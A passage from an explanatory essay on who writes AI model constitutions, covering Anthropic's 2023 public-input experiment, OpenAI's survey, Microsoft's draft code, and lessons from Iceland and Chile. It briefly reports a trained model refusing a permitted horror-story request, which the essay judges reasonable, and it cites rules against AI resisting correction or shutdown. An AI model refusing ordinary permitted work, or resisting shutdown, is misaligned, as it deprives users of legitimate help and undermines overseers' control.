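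Three people independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by discussion. The researchers then reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing two answers, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The public constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's.

Researchers from the two organisations shared the decisions, but Anthropic's staff trained and tested the models:

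| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| How the process would work | Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, with Liane Lovitt and Deep Ganguli of Anthropic |
| How to run the vote and moderate statements | Huang and Siddarth, with input from Lovitt |
| Whether to agree with each statement | The 1,002 participants |
| Where to set the cut-off, what to merge and how to word it | Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and Ganguli |
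| How to train and test the models | Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic |

Huang and colleagues describe no vote on the finished constitution. Participants judged statements one at a time, and nobody asked them whether the 75 principles worked together. Some principles conflict, such as one that favours answering questions "without filter" and another that favours the least scary response. The researchers left the model to handle these conflicts and gave every principle equal weight, although they accept that some probably mattered more to people than others.

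### What difference did the public text make?

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own constitution. It kept everything else the same, including the data, settings and number of training steps, so that any differences between the models would come from the constitutions.

About half of the concepts appeared in both texts. The public's text put more emphasis on balanced information that covers all sides of an issue, and on being accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic's text had four principles about not offending people from non-Western or poorer societies, and others about not appearing to give expert medical, legal or financial advice. The public's principles also more often described what the model should do, while Anthropic's concentrated on what it should avoid.

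On most tests the two models performed about equally well:

| Test | Model trained on the public text | Model trained on Anthropic's text |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows are Elo ratings, which researchers calculate from how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. A gap of 22 points means raters would choose the model trained on Anthropic's text as more harmless about 53% of the time. The harmlessness difference was barely statistically significant, and the helpfulness difference was not.

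The model trained on the public text showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, with a particularly large improvement on disability. But its answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion, which would follow from the public's wish for impartiality. Declining to answer may also explain some of the improvement on bias, since the bias test includes questions with too little information to answer and gives a model a better score for not guessing.

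The two models also behaved differently in conversation. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public text explained why it was real, while the other declined to take a view. The public model also refused to tell a very scary story about death, which the other model did tell. The public probably did not intend to ban horror stories, but refusing is a reasonable way to follow an instruction to choose the least scary response. Huang and colleagues chose prompts likely to show such differences, and they had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

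Anthropic seems never to have released a model trained on the full public constitution. In the Claude 3 model card, a technical document published in March 2024, Anthropic credited the project with one additional principle, on respect for disability rights. The experiment showed that a company could train a usable model on rules chosen largely by the public, but it did not commit Anthropic to doing so for its products.

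### OpenAI's grants and survey

In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each to outside teams for experiments in what it called "democratic inputs to AI." The teams tested ways for people to discuss and decide how AI should behave. OpenAI said at the outset that the results would not bind its decisions. In early 2024 it announced a new team to develop the work.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out the company's rules for how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the company revised the document in February 2025 in response to outside feedback and its own research. It was also running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules.

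In August 2025, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* reported on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language. Each reviewed between five and 20 prompts rather than commenting on the Model Spec directly. OpenAI had chosen the prompts because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, participants ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking and wrote criteria for a good answer.

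OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, and OpenAI concluded that participants largely agreed with the document. But if this figure counts pairs of answers, random guessing would score 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model had been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect what the model had learned about people's preferences rather than what the Model Spec requires.

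The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn them into proposals:

- **Automated.** A model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes to the Model Spec and tested whether each change brought the rankings closer to the participants'.
- **Led by a researcher.** A researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them.

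The researcher noticed things the automated method missed. In one conversation, for instance, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But reading responses this way would be slow with many more participants.

OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and set some aside, either on principle or because they weren't feasible. Some proposals only clarified wording that participants already agreed with in substance, while others would have changed a principle. The Model Spec ranks some rules above others, and OpenAI said it was less likely to accept changes to the higher-ranking ones, so the public had the least influence over them.

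The reviewers also considered risks that participants could not see in a single conversation. One persuasive political message may look harmless, but a rule allowing such messages could help someone manipulate large numbers of people. Participants had judged erotica without being asked to consider children's safety or emotional dependence on the model.

These are good reasons not to copy survey results directly into the rules. But OpenAI could have explained the risks to participants and asked them again, as the organizers of Iceland's deliberative poll did when they gave people arguments for and against each proposal. OpenAI did not even ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it lists this among the study's limitations. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves,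 which overstates the influence participants had in 2025.

Both companies published their participants' responses, so outside researchers can check how the companies interpreted them. However, researchers cannot tell from OpenAI's data how its reviewers weighed each proposal.

### Who wrote the rules of 2026?

Anthropic dated its new constitution for Claude 21 January 2026. It names Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as the lead authors, credits Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky, "several Claude models" and many others as contributors, and thanks colleagues and external reviewers. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that the outside experts worked in fields including law, psychology and philosophy. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that Anthropic also asked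 earlier versions of Claude for input.

Anthropic does not mention using a representative panel for its 2026 constitution like the one it used in 2023. The earlier project gave the public a large role in writing a text that governed only an experimental model. The 2026 constitution has much more authority, since the company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, says that all of Claude's other training and instructions should be consistent with it. But the public could respond to it only after Anthropic published it.

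Anthropic had said it hoped an outside community would form to critique such documents, and some outsiders did critique its constitution. In *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, written for the Integrity Institute, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend tying the constitution's undefined ethical terms to human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic had already drawn on the Universal Declaration for the constitution it used in 2023. Publication makes such criticism possible, but Anthropic did not promise to act on it. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, also raises the question of which outside actors may have a role in shaping the text.

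Microsoft invited comments at an earlier stage. On 14 September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for the models it develops itself, under the title *Humanist AI in practice: A public consultation* (Microsoft AI, 2026). Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that the company had worked on it for five to six months. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the draft a constitution of sorts. Under the draft, models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure.

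Microsoft's draft code of conduct is 37 pages long and is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Comments could therefore still change the rules before they take effect. But Microsoft chose the subjects and wrote the first version before the public saw it, whereas the participants in 2023 could add their own statements.

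Microsoft does not appear to have committed to answering comments or explaining why it rejects them. In Dziedzic's terms, this process is consultation. If Microsoft publishes the comments and a revised code, outsiders could compare them with the September draft to see which requests led to changes, as Hudson did in Iceland.

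## Which lessons carry over to AI constitutions?

An AI developer that asks the public for a constitution could shelve the result, as Iceland's parliament did when nothing bound it to act. It could also end up with a text that the wider public dislikes, as Chile's Convention did.

Few writers have compared AI constitutions with these national ones. Democracy Technologies mentions Iceland in an article on Anthropic's 2023 experiment and asks whether similar methods could produce a constitution for a chatbot. Landemore studied the Icelandic process, but her plan for AI in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* doesn't mention it. Nobody seems to have compared AI constitutions with Chile's drafts. Any lessons from Chile, and most from Iceland, are therefore inferred from how those countries drafted their constitutions rather than from findings about AI.

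### What would a real commitment look like?

Even a written promise can fail. The members of the Althingi who had made one let time run out on the bill. A developer could also break such a promise by postponing a decision until people lost interest.

Companies have dropped firmer promises than that. *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) describes how Anthropic committed to stop developing certain dangerous models even if rivals pulled ahead, presented that commitment as binding, and later weakened it. Abiri notes that OpenAI's chief executive called advertising a last resort in 2024, and that the company announced personalised ads in January 2026.

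A developer could make its promise to use the public's text harder to break by setting the terms before anyone takes part. It would need to specify how much support the text must win, when it takes effect, on what grounds the company may refuse a clause, and which models the text covers. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution for its general-access models, and some of its specialised models do not fully fit that constitution. Without a rule on coverage, a company could keep its promise by training only one experimental model on the public's text.

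It also matters what happens if no one acts. In Iceland, doing nothing was enough to stop the draft from taking effect. A developer could reverse that default by announcing that the public's text will take effect on a fixed date unless the company publishes its reasons for changing it.

Someone outside the company also has to be able to enforce the promise. Klaassen and Schroeder point out that contracts and usage policies, not the constitution, bind Anthropic and its customers in practice. A developer could write its promise into those contracts, although companies can often change them by giving notice.

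In the United States, the law could more easily be used to expose a company's broken promise than to force the company to adopt the public's text. McMullan and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that model constitutions contain speech protected by the First Amendment, so the government generally could not dictate the values in them. It could probably require companies to publish their constitutions, and it could decline to buy models that fail its specifications.

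### Who should have the final say?

In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), Abiri proposes taking the choice of AI principles away from developers. Citizens would help draft the principles for training every AI model used in their jurisdiction, whether a company or the state runs it. He argues that no democratic body now has the authority to choose such principles. He also worries that a thorough constitution written by a company makes open questions look settled.

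Part of his evidence is weaker than his argument. He treats the 50% overlap between the public's 2023 constitution and Anthropic's as 50% divergence, but two texts can cover different subjects without contradicting each other. He also says he is not trying to provide a full institutional design, and he leaves open how a draft would be approved, which is the stage where the drafts in Iceland and Chile failed.

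Frazier (2026), in the Lawfare article *Interpreting Claude's Constitution*, says Claude's constitution "lacks a traditional source of legitimacy" because its designers wrote it without the consent of the people it affects. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, also in Lawfare, calls it "a constitution of sorts" for one privately governed AI system, but thinks it is closer to a "character bible", the document in which screenwriters set out who a character is. He questions how well its liberal, individualist values will apply in other cultures, and expects to see models trained on other values.

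Klaassen and Schroeder respond to both articles, objecting that Anthropic borrows the authority of public law for a text that it alone writes, applies and revises. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* similarly calls the text "an alignment tool rather than a binding statement" of the company's beliefs.

A tool or a character description can still affect people who had no say in it, so these labels do not remove the question of authority. But Rozenshtein's description does affect how the public might contribute, because a character has to be coherent, and principles that are popular individually may not be coherent together.

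Developers give several reasons for keeping the final decision for themselves. Anthropic says its official processes "get the final say" when it disagrees with businesses or users about safety. It says humans must be able to correct a model because imperfect training may give it flawed values that nobody has noticed. OpenAI's reviewers said they had to consider risks that survey participants could not see.

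Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the need for AI "to be governed by legitimate democratic processes", but replies that nobody voted for the attempt to build such powerful systems at all. Frazier (2026) reports in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that Amodei has raised the possibility of democratic institutions shaping AI constitutions, but doubts that today's legislatures could manage it.

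The safety argument is a good reason for someone to have the power to correct a dangerous model quickly, but a weaker reason for the same company to choose how the model discusses religion or politics. Anthropic tells Claude to judge whether power is legitimate by looking at fair process, accountability and transparency. The company's own drafting does well on transparency, since anyone can read the result, but worse on accountability, because no outside body can overturn a clause.

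### Who could refuse a model constitution?

Chileans could refuse a draft by voting against it. People who object to a model constitution have other options, most of them weaker:

| Who | How they could refuse | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users | Change provider, or adjust the model's default behaviour | Few companies make the most capable models, and users cannot change every rule |
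| Businesses that build on the model | Buy another model or negotiate different terms | Switching is expensive once their work depends on the model |
| Governments | Refuse to buy the model, or regulate it | Free-speech law in the United States, and the need for the technology |
| People affected by the model who do not use it | Protest or campaign for regulation | They have no contract to cancel |
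| The model itself | Object when someone asks | Its answers reflect its training |

These options give some customers far more power than others. In 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. But Anthropic had already adapted Claude for government work. Klaassen and Schroeder quote court filings in which the company describes the government version as "less prone to refuse" some requests that it prohibits for civilians. Ordinary users who dislike a rule have no comparable power to negotiate.

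A model's agreement with its constitution is no substitute for the public's. Marginal Revolution's *Can AI models consent to their own constitutions?* (2026) notes that Claude endorses its constitution in tests, but that this may show only that training gave it those values. Anthropic has promised to ask for Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it. This feedback may help the company find mistakes, but it cannot show what people outside the company would accept.

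The fact that people keep using an AI does not prove that they accept its constitution. Most Chileans did not vote in the Convention election, and the Convention could not tell from this what they thought of its plans. A company with many users knows even less about what they think of its constitution, because most of them have probably never read it.

### Popular principles and the untested whole

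In the 2023 experiment, unlike in the Convention, a small group could not trade votes to get its favourite clause into the text. But participants never voted on the finished constitution, so it might have been one that few people would accept as a whole, even if each clause was popular.

The 2023 constitution had 75 principles. Suppose 85% of people agree with each principle in a constitution, and the other 15% would reject any constitution that contained it. If a different 15% objects to each principle, 90% of people would reject a constitution with six principles, and everyone would reject one with seven.

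The real figure was almost certainly much better than this worst case. The same people may object to several principles, and most would probably tolerate a chatbot rule they disliked. Some of those who did not agree with a statement had passed on it rather than disagreed.

People can also reject a text for what it leaves out, as the dispute over "Not with My Money" suggests. Choosing statements by consensus makes omissions more likely because contested subjects drop out, as happened in 2023 with the choice between the common good and individual liberty. Someone still has to settle such cases during training. Frazier (2026) argues in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism* that a text that lists good values but leaves hard cases to undisclosed procedures "has settled little".

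Developers have a large advantage over Chile's drafters because they can let people try out a draft. Chileans had to imagine how 388 articles would work, but a developer can train a model on a draft constitution and show people its answers to difficult questions, including ones where two principles conflict. People could then use those answers to judge the whole constitution without reading it.

### Where the comparison is weakest

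Model constitutions differ from national ones in ways that strengthen some of the lessons and weaken others:

| Difference | Iceland's lesson: secure a commitment first | Chile's lesson: test wider acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| The developer convenes, drafts and ratifies | Stronger | Stronger |
| Users live in many countries | Little changed | Stronger |
| The developer can revise the text within months | Stronger | Weaker |
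| People can change provider | Slightly weaker | Weaker for those with a real choice |
| Training may not produce what the text describes | Stronger | Stronger |

Iceland's parliament, the Althingi, did not write the draft constitution, and voters could remove members who ignored it. An AI developer can choose the participants, word the text and decide whether to use it, and users cannot vote the developer out. Without a referendum, a text that most people dislike could stay in force with nobody measuring the opposition.

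A worldwide user base makes broad acceptance harder to define. A constitution could have majority support overall and still be unpopular in entire countries. Landemore suggests breaking down the results of a global consultation by region, which would at least reveal such differences. Developers can leave more to local choice than a state can. Anthropic lets businesses and users change many of Claude's defaults, so the shared text does not have to settle every disagreement.

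Mistakes in an AI constitution may do less harm because the developer can correct a bad clause in the next version, whereas Chile's drafters were writing rules that later generations might have had to live with. But the developer can also remove a good clause just as quickly. Klaassen and Schroeder ask what recourse a hospital or university would have if it built its work around Claude and Anthropic then changed the rules. A promise to adopt the public's text is worth little unless it also covers later amendments.

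Some people can reject a company's AI constitution by changing provider, without waiting for a vote, and the risk of losing them gives the company a reason to keep its promises. But a patient cannot easily choose which model a hospital uses. Customers may also leave because of price or quality, so their leaving is no clearer a sign of what they think of the constitution than a referendum vote cast to oppose an unpopular president.

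The gap between an AI constitution's text and the trained model's behaviour has no exact national equivalent, although governments also break constitutions. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", and says it will disclose the differences, for example in the technical reports it publishes with its models. A company could adopt the public's text word for word and still release a model that departs from it. Outsiders would need to test the model as well as read the document to check whether a developer has kept its promise.

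### Would better designs have helped?

The easiest safeguard to introduce is a promise to adopt the public's proposals or give reasons for rejecting them. In Chile, this would have given the people who signed "Not with My Money" an answer. In Iceland, it might have made the governing parties take a position on the draft while they still had time to pass it. The weakness for AI constitutions is that the developer would be judging its own reasons.

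Two members of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, want AI overseers who are independent and representative and who explain their decisions. Lawfare raises the question of what would make such a privately created body legitimate. In his article on social licence, Frazier says the Oversight Board has struggled with the volume of appeals and has no direct connection to Meta's users. An AI board would probably do better to review a few disputed clauses than individual answers.

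Developers could also publish their limits before asking for proposals. Claude's constitution contains seven absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties. Anthropic could keep these fixed and open the rest to public proposals. Participants would then know from the start what they could change, rather than having a proposal fail because of a risk nobody had mentioned. South Africa's experience suggests that an independent reviewer should check proposals against the limits and explain any breach. Limits would not make participants agree about anything else, as Chile's second attempt showed, and a long enough list would leave the public with little to decide.

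A vote on the whole text by a new representative sample would address the package problem most directly. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it would easily detect a defeat as large as Chile's in 2022. The sample should include people who know little about AI, whom the 2023 experiment screened out.

The vote also has to happen while the text can still change. Polls pointed to a defeat months before the referendum, but by then the Convention had approved many articles that its rules did not let it reopen. A developer could test versions with different clauses, as in a conjoint experiment, to find out which clauses reduce support the most. Such a vote would estimate what the public would accept, but it would not amount to consent from the millions of people outside the sample.

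If the sample rejects the draft, another text has to remain in force. If that text were the company's own constitution, a company that preferred it would have as little reason to compromise as the Republicans on the Chilean Council had. After the first successful vote, the fallback could be the last version a sample approved. Before then, the company could keep its own text temporarily and commit to a deadline for revising and resubmitting the draft. It could also reserve the right to fix a dangerous clause at once, provided that a new sample reviewed the change later.

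After Chile's two defeats, Gardels suggested combining several of these ideas by having randomly chosen citizens write a constitution with experts and submit it to their fellow citizens. Random selection would avoid elections that exaggerate one side's support. Voters might still reject the draft, because members who have spent months studying a subject may disagree with people who have not.

Landemore asks Anthropic to open the next revision of its constitution to the public, and proposes a global process in three stages. First, AI models would consult huge numbers of people online and produce a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft with each other online. Finally, citizens' assemblies would meet around the world, and a last, global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

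That assembly would judge the whole document, but the interim draft might be in use for years before then. Landemore compares the result's legal status to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which gains influence as people invoke it. Developers could still ignore the result, as the Althingi ignored the 2012 referendum, though she expects that doing so would hurt their reputations.

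Frazier's proposal gives developers a financial reason to use a publicly chosen constitution. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would spend three months learning about AI and then select three constitutions from a pool. Companies and research organisations could submit texts, and so could members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. A federal agency would evaluate how models trained on each one performed. Developers could ignore the council's choices, but they would lose access to federal contracts that required one of the three.

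This proposal deals with Iceland's problem better than a voluntary promise does, because ignoring the result would cost money. Choosing among complete texts also avoids assembling a constitution from separately popular clauses, and offering three means that no single text has to satisfy everyone. But a sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about ten points, and the wider public would not vote on their choices. The signature rule would favour well-funded organisations, as Chile's popular initiatives did. The council would also represent only Americans, and a later government could drop the purchasing rule.
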